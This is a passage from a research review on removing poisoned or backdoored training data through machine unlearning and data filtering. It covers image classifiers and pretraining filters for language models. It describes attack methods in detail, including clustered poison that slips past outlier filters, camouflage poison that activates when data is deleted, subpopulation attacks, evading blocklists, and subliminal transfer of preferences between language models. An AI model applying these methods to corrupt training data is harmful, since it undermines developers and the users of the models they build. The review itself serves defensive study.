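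Block and colleagues tested MinNorm-OG on a small network that had learned a sine curve from data containing poisoned points, all at a height of 1.5. They measured the largest distance between the network's output and the true curve. After 100 passes through the data, the median was 1.07 for MinNorm-OG, 1.85 for fine-tuning and 27.7 for gradient ascent. After 1,000 passes, MinNorm-OG reached 0.84, which is still a large error on a curve that runs between −1 and 1. The method addresses the proposed explanation for the failures, but Block and colleagues didn't test it on the four kinds of poison that Pawelczyk and colleagues used.

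Gradient ascent did better in *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026), which studies poisoned text-summarization models. With 10% of the data poisoned, it scored an average of nearly 85% on a measure of recovery across nine models and six datasets, compared with 100% for retraining. The defense has to detect the poison before unlearning it, so missed examples may account for some of the difference.

### Simple patches and flipped labels

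In *MUBox*, Li and colleagues had much more success removing a patch backdoor like the one in the running example. They added a 4×4 patch to the corner of 5,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, a tenth of the training set, and labelled them all "airplane". Given the full list of these pictures, most methods cut the attack success rate to a low level and kept accuracy on ordinary pictures high. The retrained model's rate was about 10%, because a tenth of the test pictures really are airplanes.

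Five methods failed. L-CODEC made the model label everything as an airplane. The other four came from a 2023 unlearning competition. Of these, FCS preserved accuracy but left the attack working 35% of the time, and the attack success rate also stayed high after MSG, CT and NIU. Surprisingly, a "second-order" update was not among the failures, although it barely changed the model in other *MUBox* tests, even when the target was a whole class.

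A low attack success rate doesn't prove that the model has recovered. The model may avoid the attacker's label but still call a horse with the trigger patch a frog. Schoepf and colleagues therefore distinguish avoiding the poisoned label from restoring the correct one, which they call healing. The trigger can also survive inside the model. Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues (2026) edited the last layer of a backdoored network in *Forgetting by Rewriting* so that the attack rarely worked. A single training step on 120 clean and eight poisoned pictures restored the attack, but the same step had almost no effect of this kind on a clean model. Their edit used an incomplete list of the poison, so the methods in *MUBox* may do better.

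*MUBox* also tested flipped labels, where the attacker swaps the labels of some pictures between pairs of classes. With 2,500 flipped labels, several methods restored accuracy on the affected class, but after some of them the model still gave the poisoned pictures their false labels. Unrolling (which tries to reverse part of the training), SCRUB, SalUn, FCS and NIU worked best.

The ranking changed with 5,000 flipped labels. Fine-tuning with a penalty that favors sparse weights gave the best balance, although it had been among the methods that left the false labels in place at 2,500. Li and colleagues took each method's settings from its original paper, so some of these reversals may have occurred because those settings suited one forget set better than the other.

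An earlier study, *Machine Unlearning of Features and Labels* (Warnecke, Pirch and colleagues, 2023), found that the amount of poison matters. It also swapped labels between pairs of CIFAR-10 classes. Its method corrects the labels instead of deleting the pictures, by estimating how the weights would have changed if the labels had been right. With 2,500 flipped labels, both this method and fine-tuning came close to the original accuracy in seconds, while retraining took 15 minutes. Neither the method nor fine-tuning could repair the damage from 10,000 flipped labels.

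The number of flipped labels did not affect sharded retraining, as in SISA, because it retrained every shard on the corrected data. But it had the lowest accuracy in the experiment and was slower than retraining a single model. Warnecke and colleagues judged success by test accuracy alone. The *MUBox* results suggest that test accuracy can recover while the model still gives the poisoned pictures their false labels.

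### Why the results disagree

SCRUB and Selective Synaptic Dampening appear in both *MUBox* and the study by Pawelczyk and colleagues, on the same dataset and the same type of network. Both methods disabled the patch, but SCRUB didn't remove the targeted poison, and Selective Synaptic Dampening didn't remove the Gaussian noise.

To count unlearning as successful, Pawelczyk and colleagues required it to match retraining, while *MUBox* required a large drop in attack success with little loss of accuracy. Fine-tuning might meet the looser *MUBox* standard on indiscriminate poison, but it would still fail on the Gaussian noise, which it left untouched.

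Limited computation and poor tuning probably aren't the main reasons. In *MUBox*'s timings for a smaller deletion, SCRUB took 3% as long as retraining, SalUn 8% and Selective Synaptic Dampening under 1%, all within the budget that Pawelczyk and colleagues allowed. Pawelczyk and colleagues also searched for good settings for at least some of their tests, which should have given their methods an advantage over methods with borrowed settings.

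The amount of poison could matter, since the patch was on 10% of the pictures and most of the subtler attacks used 1.5%. In the Gaussian experiments, raising the share to 2.5% made little difference, but nobody has compared the patch with the subtler attacks at equal amounts.

That leaves the type of attack as the most likely explanation. Pawelczyk and colleagues also favor it, arguing that Selective Synaptic Dampening did better in earlier studies because those attacks were less adversarial. A patch with a false label teaches the model a link between one feature and one wrong answer, which gives an unlearning method something definite to undo. Targeted and Gaussian poison come with correct labels, so training a model to get those pictures wrong doesn't address what the poison did. This reasoning is plausible but untested, and it can't be the whole explanation, because the "Disney" backdoor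 in GPT-2 had both a trigger and false labels, and no method removed it fully.

In *MUBox*, sparse fine-tuning disabled the backdoor even though the retained pictures don't contain the patch. If the argument about directions is right, training on those pictures shouldn't correct what the model learned about the patch. The penalty in sparse fine-tuning may have removed the patch's effect, since it shrinks weights that the clean pictures don't need, much as Block and colleagues recommend. *MUBox* doesn't include fine-tuning without the penalty, which would have tested this directly.

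Fine-tuning can also look much better when the data is not poisoned. *Leveraging Per-Instance Privacy for Machine Unlearning* measures loss barriers, which are how far the loss rises along a path between two models' weights. After fine-tuning, the barrier fell to about the level expected without the forgotten data. This may be because poison is harder to remove than ordinary examples, but the two studies also used different tests. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to plant equal amounts of patch, targeted and Gaussian poison in the same classifier and tune every method the same way.

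## What happens when only part of the planted data has been found?

If a developer finds only some of the poison, removing it and retraining can leave a backdoor fully working, because the new model still learns it from the missed examples. A few methods can remove a simple backdoor using only a small sample of its poison, but they do worse on other kinds of planted data. Most of the evidence is also based on the assumption that the found examples are a random sample of the poison, which a real search is unlikely to produce.

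### Why retraining stops being the right reference

Goel and colleagues call this problem corrective unlearning. The goal is to undo the harm from all the manipulated examples, including those the developer has missed. If *S_m* is the full set of manipulated examples and *S_f* is the part the developer has found, the identified fraction is α = |*S_f*| / |*S_m*|. The found examples become the forget set, and the missed ones stay in the retain set, where they look like ordinary data.

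In the running example, a developer who finds 80% of the 500 patched pictures removes 400 and leaves 100, about 0.2% of the remaining data. Retraining then exactly meets the usual definition of unlearning, since the new model never trains on the 400. But the other 100 are still in its training data, and in Goel and colleagues' experiment the backdoor persisted. They saw similar trends when they planted only 100 patched pictures.

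Any method that imitates the retrained model well will imitate its backdoor too. Goel and colleagues therefore measure corrected accuracy, which is accuracy against the true labels on the kind of inputs the manipulation affects. For the patch, those inputs are new pictures with the patch added. They measure accuracy on all other inputs separately. The reference is a model retrained without any of the poison. A developer with an incomplete list can't build that model, but experimenters can because they planted the poison themselves.

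### A planted patch and a planted confusion

Goel and colleagues tested the patch backdoor, on 1% of the training pictures, and interclass confusion, in which the attacker swaps labels between two classes on half of the pictures in each. For interclass confusion, they swapped cat and dog labels in CIFAR-10, which alters 10% of the data, and maple and oak labels in CIFAR-100, which alters 1%. They ran each of five methods three times at every identified fraction from 10% to 100%, in steps of ten points. One method, Bad Teacher, trains the model to imitate an untrained network on the forget set and the original model on everything else.

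The table shows how well each method corrected the two manipulations when the list was incomplete. The last two columns give the average change in accuracy on unaffected CIFAR-10 pictures, in percentage points.

| Method | Patch backdoor | Confusion | Accuracy change, backdoor | Accuracy change, confusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | No improvement below 80% found | Improves steadily as more is found | +0.75 | +0.44 |
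| Fine-tuning on the retain set | Poor | Better than SCRUB | +0.97 | +0.79 |
| SCRUB | Poor, but better than fine-tuning | Worse than fine-tuning | +0.69 | −3.27 |
| Bad Teacher | Poor | Poor | +0.29 | +0.23 |
| Selective Synaptic Dampening | Works with 10% found | No improvement | −8.94 | −1.63 |

Retraining probably gives different results for the two manipulations because they differ in how much of the remaining data contradicts the missed examples. Half of the 5,000 cat pictures are labelled "dog", so a model trained on all of them gets contradictory evidence about cats. Each mislabelled picture the developer removes makes that evidence more reliable. If the developer finds and removes half of the mislabelled pictures, 1,250 wrong labels remain alongside 2,500 correct ones. If the developer finds 80%, only 500 wrong labels remain.

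No clean picture has the patch, so every patched picture left in the training data is labeled "airplane", whether 500 remain or 100. The backdoor should disappear only when too few are left for the model to learn the pattern.

This suggests that the number of examples missed matters more than the fraction found. If 100 patched pictures are enough for a backdoor, a developer facing 500 must find more than 80% of them, and one facing 1,000 must find more than 90%. The number needed for a backdoor depends on the network and the data. In a different set-up, *Δ-Influence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) needed 350 patched pictures for an effective backdoor in CIFAR-100.

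When only a few labels are swapped, testing only on new pictures can mislead an evaluator. When Goel and colleagues swapped fewer labels, the model made hardly any extra mistakes on new pictures of the two classes, so there was little to correct by that measure. But after unlearning, the model still gave many of the mislabelled training pictures their false labels. Goel and colleagues recommend checking new pictures and training pictures separately.

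### Why dampening works on the patch

Selective Synaptic Dampening removed the backdoor when only 50 of the 500 poisoned pictures had been found. The other 450 stayed in the retain set, but the method never trains on that set, so they can't reinforce the backdoor. It uses the retain set to estimate how much each weight matters to ordinary data. This estimate is an average over all the pictures, and the 450 missed ones are less than 1% of them, so they barely affect it.

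The method decides which weights to shrink by dividing each weight's importance to the forget set by its importance to the rest of the data. Goel and colleagues plotted this ratio for every weight. A few weights had ratios as high as about 800 with the patch, but none reached 200 with the confusion of cats with dogs. They conclude that a few weights link the patch to its false label, so shrinking those weights breaks the link. The confusion is spread over many weights that the model also needs for other purposes.

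The plots fit this explanation, though they compare only two manipulations. On CIFAR-10, the confusion also involved ten times as many pictures as the backdoor, which could have affected the ratios. This difference in number can't fully explain the results, because on CIFAR-100 both manipulations altered 1% of the data and the method still failed on the confusion.

The 8.94-point loss on CIFAR-10 is large for a model that started at 90.52% accuracy. The loss was 3.25 points on CIFAR-100, where the network was much larger. Both figures come from favorable conditions, because Goel and colleagues tried 50 combinations of settings at each identified fraction and kept the one with the best balance between overall accuracy and the share of the found poison whose label changed. They found that the method's results depended heavily on these settings.

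Having fewer possible labels can also make the problem easier. Goel and colleagues planted the patch in medical scans that a model sorts into two categories, with and without tumor tissue. SCRUB had done poorly on the ten-class backdoor, but here it worked with much less of the poison identified. SCRUB pushes the model away from the false label, and with two categories the only other label is the correct one.

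### Potion

In *Potion*, Schoepf, Foster and Brintrup (2024) tried to keep the benefits of Selective Synaptic Dampening while doing less damage. They changed how the method measures importance and how it decides when to stop.

They suspected that much of the damage came from weights whose importance to ordinary data had been underestimated. When that estimate is close to zero, a small error in the weight's estimated importance to the poison can greatly change the ratio between the two. The weight can then look specific to the poison, and the method shrinks it even though the model needs it. An earlier variant measured importance by how strongly each weight affects the squared length of the model's output vector. Potion uses the length itself, which produces fewer extreme values.

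The stopping rule deals with a problem that arises only when some poison is missing from the list. A developer would normally watch accuracy on the retain set for damage. But the missed pictures stay in the retain set with their false labels, and a model that has lost the backdoor will no longer predict those labels. With 450 missed pictures in CIFAR-10, a perfect repair could lower measured accuracy by up to 0.9 points, and a developer might mistake the drop for damage.

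Potion instead measures how often the model gives the found poison its false labels, and shrinks weights more and more aggressively until that rate falls to 20% of its original level. The target isn't zero because about a tenth of the patched pictures really are airplanes, and the model should still label them as airplanes. Forcing it to mislabel them would require damaging it. Schoepf and colleagues suspect that this caused some of the large accuracy losses in the earlier experiment, where the search for settings rewarded any change of label on the found poison.

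The table gives averages over ten fractions of the poison identified, three amounts of poison (100, 500 and 1,000 pictures) and both CIFAR datasets. "Healed" means accuracy on patched pictures relative to that of a model retrained without poison.

| Method | Poison healed | Change in other accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Potion | 93.72% | −1.41 |
| Selective Synaptic Dampening | 83.41% | −5.68 |
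| Retraining without the found poison | 40.68% | +0.04 |
| Untreated model | 18.24% | 0 |

The 40.68% average for retraining includes the tests in which the developer had found all of the poison, where retraining heals everything by definition. It also suggests that the 80% threshold doesn't hold in every test. If retraining had done nothing whenever the developer found 80% or less, and had healed the model completely at 90% and 100%, its average would have been (8 × 18.24 + 2 × 100) / 10, or 34.6%. Retraining must have helped at 80% or less in some of the tests, probably those with only 100 poisoned pictures, where finding 80% leaves just 20.

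Even when Schoepf and colleagues gave Potion only one poisoned image from the CIFAR datasets, it healed 68% of the poison on average, while Selective Synaptic Dampening did no better than leaving the model untreated.

They also tested other triggers on a different kind of network and a ten-class subset of ImageNet, using the same settings. Potion healed 97.28% of the poison when the trigger was a patch and 97.67% when the patch was in a random corner of each picture. It healed 80.78% when the trigger was a faint wave pattern over the whole picture, but only 23.61% when it was given a single example of that pattern. They suggest that a pattern mixed into the whole image is harder to separate from what the model should keep. Potion healed 70.83% when the trigger was a patch on the full ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes.

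Schoepf and colleagues deliberately left out switched labels, arguing that a model has to memorize each mislabelled picture individually, so nothing learned from the found ones would help with the missed ones. This may be true of scattered labelling errors, but it isn't entirely true of interclass confusion. In Goel and colleagues' larger tests, the swapped labels made the model confuse new cats and dogs as well, so the mislabelled pictures must have taught it something in common. Potion's results therefore apply to backdoors and are weak evidence about other manipulations.

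### Unlearning without the forget set

Most unlearning methods need the forget set, so a company has to keep people's data after they have asked for its deletion. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (Newatia, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) presents RELOAD, a method that lets the company delete the data immediately.

At the end of training, the company saves the gradient of the loss on the whole training set, which is one number per weight. When it later removes some data, it calculates the gradient on what remains. Because the total loss is a sum over examples,

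∇*L*(forget set) = ∇*L*(all data) − ∇*L*(retain set),

so subtraction recovers the gradient of the deleted data. RELOAD takes one step of gradient ascent in that direction. It then resets the weights for which the forget set's gradient is smallest compared with the gradient on all the data, and finally fine-tunes the model on the retain set. Newatia and colleagues reason that a small gradient means a weight already fits the deleted data well. This is almost the reverse of the rule in Selective Synaptic Dampening, which treats a weight as important to the forget set when the loss there is especially sensitive to it.

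Newatia and colleagues repeated the corrective experiments and found that RELOAD had the highest corrected accuracy in most of them, even when the developer had identified only 10% of the manipulated data. With 100 patched pictures in CIFAR-10, RELOAD did well whatever fraction of them had been identified. It took between a seventh and two-fifths as long as retraining, depending on the test. Bad Teacher did better than RELOAD on the CIFAR-100 backdoor, but it took 68% as long as retraining, compared with about 25% for RELOAD. Its better result there is hard to reconcile with Goel and colleagues' finding that Bad Teacher did poorly on both manipulations.

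It is also unclear why RELOAD's last step doesn't restore the backdoor. That step fine-tunes the model on data that still includes the missed poison, and retraining from scratch on the same data does teach the model the trigger. The fine-tuning may end before the model relearns a pattern that appears in so few pictures. If so, longer fine-tuning might bring the backdoor back, and a developer who hadn't identified the trigger would have no way to notice.

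### Is the found poison a random sample?

Goel and colleagues assume that the found examples are a uniform sample of all the poison, as they would be if staff checked a random part of the data and caught all the poison in it. To find a given share of the poison this way, staff have to inspect about the same share of the data. Finding 80% of the poison in CIFAR-10 would mean inspecting about 40,000 of the 50,000 pictures, and inspecting 80% of a web-scale collection would be impractical. A developer who has found most of the poison has therefore probably used an automatic detector, which finds the examples that stand out by whatever measure it uses. The assumption therefore becomes less plausible as the identified fraction rises along the published curves.

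A developer could also use the found poison to search for more. Goel and colleagues note that success depends on how many examples the developer has, how many dimensions the data have and how hard the manipulation is to detect. In most of their tests, the found set had at most a few hundred pictures, each consisting of 3,072 numbers. Theory suggests that with so few examples and so many dimensions, finding more may be impossible if the manipulation is well hidden.

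Δ-Influence starts its search from a single picture that the finished model gets wrong because of the poison. It estimates how much each training picture contributed to the mistake, using the kind of influence formula that Koh and colleagues studied. On its own, this estimate identifies poison badly. Li and colleagues therefore blur, rotate or recolor the affected picture, give it a random label, and calculate every influence again. The influence of poisoned training pictures should fall sharply because these changes break the link between the trigger and the false label, while the influence of clean pictures should show no consistent pattern. They repeat this with several transformations and flag the training pictures whose influence falls in nearly all of them.

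They tested the method on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 against three attacks: a patch, a faint pattern spread over the whole image, and the kind of targeted poison that Pawelczyk and colleagues had found hard to unlearn. Retraining without the flagged images brought the attack success rate below 5% in all six combinations of dataset and attack, compared with three for the next best detectors.

In the same study, Li and colleagues tested biased identification. Δ-Influence found only 19.4% of the 500 poisoned pictures for the targeted poison in CIFAR-10. They retrained once without the pictures it had flagged and once without the poisoned pictures it had missed.

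| Dataset | Share of the poison removed | Which part | Attack success after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 19.4% | Found by Δ-Influence | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 80.6% | Missed by Δ-Influence | 100% |
| CIFAR-100 | 62.4% | Found by Δ-Influence | 0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 37.6% | Missed by Δ-Influence | 100% |

In this attack, which examples the developer finds can matter far more than how many. Li and colleagues conclude that a small part of the poison caused nearly all of the attack's effect. A different detector could find 80% of the poison without weakening the attack, and a curve based on random samples would not reveal this risk.

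The comparison isn't quite even, though, because Δ-Influence also removed many clean pictures. It removed roughly 2,900 pictures in the CIFAR-10 test, of which only 97 (about 3.3%) were poisoned, while the second retraining removed 403 poisoned pictures and no clean ones. Removing the clean pictures may have helped to stop the attack, since some of them may have supported the wrong answer too. Removing a random 19.4% of the poison, along with the same clean pictures, would separate this effect from the effect of which poisoned pictures were removed. Each run also targets only one test picture, and the results are averages over three runs.

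Li and colleagues found that the result depends on where the developer starts the search. When they started from a poisoned training picture instead of an affected test picture, the search found 8.4% of the poison in CIFAR-10, and the attack still worked every time. In CIFAR-100, it found 84% and the attack failed. Searching from one poisoned picture is therefore an unreliable way to find the rest.

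Li and colleagues report that their whole-image pattern, unlike the targeted poison, persists unless the developer removes nearly all of the poisoned pictures, so it also isn't safe to assume that an attack will depend on a few examples. They recommend the pattern as a harder test for corrective unlearning than the patch.

False alarms change which unlearning method looks best. Goel and colleagues gave every method a list that was incomplete but contained only poison. Δ-Influence's lists for the patch were nearly complete but contained several clean pictures for each poisoned one. With these lists, retraining and fine-tuning worked best. SCRUB and Selective Synaptic Dampening removed the backdoor but lost a lot of accuracy, presumably because they also erased what the model had learned from the clean pictures. A developer choosing a method would need to know whether the detector is more likely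 to miss poison or to flag clean data. A test that varies only the fraction of poison identified doesn't measure the effect of flagging clean data.

### When deleting part of the data causes the harm

An attacker can also arrange for a partial deletion to activate the poison. *Hidden Poison*, by Di, Douglas and colleagues, describes an attacker who adds two sets of examples to the training data. The first, the poison, would make the model misclassify a particular picture, but the second, the camouflage, cancels this effect, so the trained model behaves normally. The attacker then asks the company that trained the model to delete the camouflage, as a person with a right to deletion might. When the company retrains without the camouflage, the poison remains and the new model misclassifies the picture.

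This attack shows that deleting data can make a model less safe even when the company does exactly what the request and the usual definition of unlearning require. A developer cleaning up suspicious data could in principle cause the same harm by removing the camouflage before finding the poison.

In CIFAR-10 tests where the poison worked without camouflage, the camouflage hid it at least 70% of the time for four types of network and about 30% of the time for two others. The model's overall accuracy hardly changed, so ordinary testing would not have revealed the attack. On two harder datasets, the poison worked in only 25% to 50% of five runs, so those rates are rough. Di and colleagues note that other researchers have since found defenses against the poisoning technique used in these tests, although an attacker could substitute another.

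A company might screen deletion requests for manipulated examples. Arazzi, Nocera and Vinod P. (2025), in *When Forgetting Triggers Backdoors*, designed an attack that avoids such screening because the request contains only unaltered pictures. The attacker first adds a weak trigger to correctly labelled training pictures from several classes, so that the model doesn't associate it strongly with any one class. Unlearning the chosen clean pictures then weakens the competing associations and leaves the one the attacker wants. Arazzi and colleagues report a success rate more than 32% higher than an earlier attack of this type.

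In both attacks, the requester chooses what to delete based on how the deletion will affect the model. Di and colleagues connect their work to research on adaptive deletion, including *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (Gupta, Jung and colleagues, 2021). A request is adaptive if it depends on models the company has already released. Such requests can undermine even an unlearning method that looks exact.

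Sharded retraining, as in SISA, can produce a different distribution of models from starting again with the remaining records, even when the affected shard is retrained perfectly. Suppose a company assigns each person's record at random to one of two shards, trains a model on each and releases both models. If people decide in advance whether to request deletion, the remaining records are still divided as randomly as they would be in a fresh start. But suppose someone works out from the released models which records share a shard with Alice's, and gets them all deleted. Alice's record is now certain to be alone in its shard. If the company had started again and assigned the remaining records at random, hers would usually share a shard with others.

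## Does a data filter that catches ordinary examples also catch structured or planted ones?

A filter that catches ordinary unwanted examples often misses structured or planted ones. Some filters flag examples that the rest of the data contradicts, so they can miss planted examples that support one another. Others flag text that matches a description of the target, so they can miss text that influences a model without matching any description. A filter's recall, the share of unwanted examples it catches, can therefore be high on ordinary examples and low on planted ones.

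### Random wrong labels

The simplest filters for wrong labels use a classifier's loss. The developer trains the classifier on all the data for a while, then drops the examples with the highest loss or gives them less weight. A confidence-based filter drops the examples with the lowest *p*, the probability that the classifier assigns to the given label. With the usual loss, −log *p*, both filters rank the examples identically. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.05 gives a loss of about 3.

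Random errors are easy for such filters to catch. Suppose an experimenter gives random wrong labels to 40% of CIFAR-10. Of the 5,000 horses, 3,000 are still labelled "horse", and each of the other nine labels gets only about 222. A network that learns what most horse pictures have in common will predict "horse", so the wrong labels will have a high loss. Networks also tend to learn these common patterns before they memorize individual errors, so the filter can catch the errors before then.

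### Mistakes by people and search engines

Real labelling errors are less evenly spread than random ones. In *Beyond Synthetic Noise*, Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2019) collected pictures that an image search had returned for the wrong class, and paid people to confirm that the labels were wrong. They used these pictures to replace correctly labelled ones in two standard datasets, at ten levels from 0% to 80% of the data. For comparison, they also made versions of the datasets with random wrong labels.

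They tested MentorNet and their own method, MentorMix. In its simplest form, MentorNet ignores every example whose loss is above a moving threshold. MentorMix adds training on blends of pictures that probably have correct labels. The table shows, for networks trained from scratch, how many percentage points each method added to the accuracy of standard training, averaged over the ten levels.

| Dataset | Method | Gain with random errors | Gain with search errors |
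|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-ImageNet (100 classes) | MentorNet | 3.5 | 0.2 |
| Mini-ImageNet (100 classes) | MentorMix | 12.6 | 2.1 |
| Stanford Cars (196 models) | MentorNet | 3.0 | 1.2 |
| Stanford Cars (196 models) | MentorMix | 13.9 | 5.9 |

The gains are smaller for search errors partly because those errors did less damage. On Mini-ImageNet, standard training reached 64.9% accuracy with search errors and 58.3% with random ones. Jiang and colleagues conclude that search errors are less harmful but harder to overcome. They scored each method at its most accurate point during training, which a developer could not identify without a set of correct labels. This probably inflates the results for random errors most, because accuracy fell further from its peak with those errors.

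Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, reached a different conclusion about harm. They had three paid workers label each training picture in CIFAR-10. Their hardest version uses a wrong label wherever any worker gave one, which makes 40.21% of the labels wrong. They then made artificial labels with the same rate of each confusion. For example, the same share of trucks had the label "automobile". The two sets of labels differ only in which pictures have each wrong label.

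With the hardest labels, standard training was 9.0 points less accurate when the label errors were human than when they were artificial. The gap was 2.6 points for Co-teaching+, in which two networks select low-loss examples for each other, and 0.3 for Divide-Mix, which also learns from the pictures whose labels it rejects. ELR was 1.6 points more accurate with the human errors. On CIFAR-100 the gaps were small for every method, and in several cases accuracy was higher with the human errors.

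The difference on CIFAR-10 arises because people tend to make the same mistake about similar pictures. Suppose workers label 30% of trucks "automobile". If the errors are random, 70% of every type of truck still has the right label. But if the errors fall mostly on pickups, 80% of pickups might be mislabeled. The model then learns that pickups are automobiles, which gives the few correct labels a high loss, so a loss filter would drop them and keep the errors. Wei and colleagues also found that networks memorize human errors more easily than artificial ones.

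The two studies disagree about harm mainly because they use different comparisons. Jiang and colleagues compare real errors with errors spread over all the classes, and many of their search errors are examples that belong to none of the classes. Both studies measure the final model's accuracy and don't report recall, the share of wrong labels a filter catches.

### Poison placed to look normal

An attacker can make wrong examples outnumber the right ones nearby. In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) tested this against five filters that remove outliers. The first drops examples far from the center of their class, and the second measures that distance only along the line between the two classes' centers. The third drops examples with high loss. The fourth finds the few directions that account for most of the variation in the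 data and drops examples that depart from them. The last drops examples far from their fifth-nearest neighbor.

The attacker added poison equal to 3% of the clean data, and each filter removed 5% of each class. For a collection of 4,137 emails, that meant about 124 poisoned emails and more than 200 removals. Each filter could therefore have removed all the poison, but none did, and a spam classifier's error rate rose from 3% to 24% whichever filter the developer used. On film reviews, the error rate rose from 12% to 29%. Older attacks, designed without filters in mind, failed.

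In the first part of the attack, the attacker places the poison in a few tight clusters. Each poisoned example then has close neighbors, even if the whole cluster is far from the clean data. Its loss is also likely to be low, because the model can fit the entire cluster at once. Koh and colleagues prove that clustering does not weaken the attack on two common kinds of linear classifier if the region that the filter allows for each class is convex (without dents or holes). The attacker can then produce any weights that scattered poison could produce by placing the same amount of poison at two points, one per class. A filter for exact duplicates would not help much, because the attacker can add a little random noise to each copy.

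Clustering does not defeat the filters based on distance from a center, because 3% of the data can barely move the center. The attacker therefore searches for the most damaging examples within the distance these filters allow.

These attackers knew the clean training data, the test data and the training procedure, which real attackers may not. Their emails were lists of word counts that might not correspond to any sentence a person would write, so a human reader could notice them. The attack was also weaker on some data, with one version raising the error rate from 1% to only 8% on pictures of dogs and fish and hardly affecting a classifier of handwritten digits. But the main argument does not depend on these details. Koh and colleagues point out that outlier detectors suit errors that arise independently, whereas an attacker can place all the poison together.

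### Poison aimed at one group

In a subpopulation attack, the poison affects one coherent group and leaves the rest of the model's behavior mostly unchanged. In *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*, Jagielski, Severi and colleagues (2020) find groups of similar examples by clustering a network's internal representations, then add mislabeled examples from one group to the training data. The attacker doesn't need a trigger or have to alter the pictures people later give the model. On CIFAR-10, 126 added pictures produced an error rate of 74% on one group.

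Poisoning can harm a particular demographic group. On census data, an attack aimed at Black women whose education ended with high school cut the model's accuracy for them from 91.4% to 76.7%. *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks* (2023) found that groups in the same data differ widely in how vulnerable they are, so an average over groups would hide the worst cases.

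Jagielski and colleagues also compared coherent and random targets. They used a targeted attack with 500 poisoned CIFAR-10 pictures to try to make a model misclassify 30 chosen pictures. The attack succeeded on an average of 7.2% of the 30 when they were random pictures of one class, and 13.4% when they came from one cluster within a class.

They then tested two filters. TRIM trains a model on all the data, keeps the examples with the lowest loss, retrains on those, and repeats. SEVER removes examples that pull the model's weights in unusual directions. The researchers gave both filters the exact number of poisoned examples, which a real developer would not know. The table shows the accuracy lost on four groups of faces when the attacker added twice as many poisoned examples as the group had members.

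| Group | No filter | TRIM | SEVER |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 points | −2 points | 17 points |
| 2 | 31 points | 6 points | 17 points |
| 3 | 29 points | 19 points | 18 points |
| 4 | 24 points | 26 points | 18 points |

TRIM repaired the first group completely and made the fourth slightly worse. The researchers use artificial data with three groups of 20 points to show how that can happen. When they added 30 poisoned points to one group, the poison outnumbered the genuine points, so the model learned the false label. TRIM then dropped the genuine points because they had the higher loss. Finding all the poison may not be enough either. In one test, a detector that examines a trained model's activations caught 100% of the poison, but it removed a quarter of the training set and left most of the damage.

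Jagielski and colleagues prove a limit on filtering for classifiers that decide each group's label from that group's examples alone. If *n* training examples fall into *k* groups, at least one group has at most *n*/*k* members. An attacker can add a copy of that group with every label reversed. The training data then contains two equally large sets that contradict each other, and nothing in the data shows which one is genuine. With 50,000 examples in 100 groups, 500 poisoned examples would be enough. The proof covers only two-class problems and filters that receive no outside information. The researchers note that a carefully checked set of examples from every group would avoid the problem.

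### Filters for language-model training data

Filters for language models usually start with a description of what to remove, so they do not rely on contradictions in the data. Their measured recall depends on how well the test documents represent everything the description should cover.

O'Brien and colleagues built the blocklist in *Deep Ignorance* from 6,178 terms found in research papers on biology relevant to weapons. They tested it on other papers from the same collection and on versions that a language model had rewritten as lectures, exams and articles. They report a recall of 98.02% on this set, and 98.21% after adding web pages that a language model had judged relevant.

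The second figure does not measure how many relevant web pages the blocklist misses. The researchers chose the added pages from those the blocklist had already flagged, so it was certain to catch them all. The published counts confirm this. The blocklist caught about 9,588 of 9,782 papers and rewritten versions, and adding the 1,027 web pages to both counts gives 10,615 of 10,809, or 98.21%. Nobody measured the blocklist's recall on pages that discuss the same subject without the listed terms.

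The model trained on the remaining text is a better guide to the blocklist's effect on ordinary text. It scored 34.7% on multiple-choice questions that other models could not reliably answer from the options alone. A model trained on all the text scored 43.2%, and guessing would score 25%, so the filter removed about half of the model's advantage over guessing. The rest may come from relevant text that the filter missed, general knowledge of biology, or clues in the questions.

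*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. The researchers labelled tokens automatically, using the internal features of a language model, and trained a small classifier to reproduce the labels. On educational web pages that it had not trained on, the classifier's F1 score was 0.894. F1 combines recall with precision, which is the share of flagged tokens that really are medical:

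F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Since precision cannot exceed 1, a score of 0.894 means that recall is at least 81%, though it could be much higher. This recall is measured against the automatic labels, which contain errors.

The same project's classifier for whole documents had a higher classification score, 0.941, but filtering whole documents suppressed medical ability much less than filtering single tokens. Filtering single tokens affected the largest model's predictions of medical text as much as cutting its training computation by a factor of more than 7,000, compared with a factor of about 30 for filtering whole documents. The two scores count different units, so a developer can't compare them directly. The researchers also warn that some text improves a model's medical ability without containing medical knowledge, and a classifier trained to find that knowledge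 may miss such text.

Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic used a classifier to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from pretraining data (*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, 2025). The filtered model's accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities, measured relative to random guessing, was 33% lower. Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) reports that OpenAI also filtered such text from the training data of an open-weight model, and quotes a researcher who complained that companies reveal very little about this work.

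All of these figures describe text that people wrote for reasons other than evading a filter. The blocklist's test documents include papers rewritten to add variety, not to avoid the listed terms. An attacker who knew that the filter needed two of those terms to flag a document could use only one.

### Poison that does not mention its subject

The hardest case for a content-based filter is poison whose content appears unrelated to its effect. Cloud and colleagues (2025) described subliminal learning, in which one model picks up another's preferences by training on its apparently unrelated output. A "teacher" model with a preference for owls produced strings of numbers, and a "student" model trained on those numbers acquired the same preference. The effect almost disappeared when teacher and student came from different model families. This suggests that it depends on both models starting from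 the same weights, which would limit its use to an attacker.

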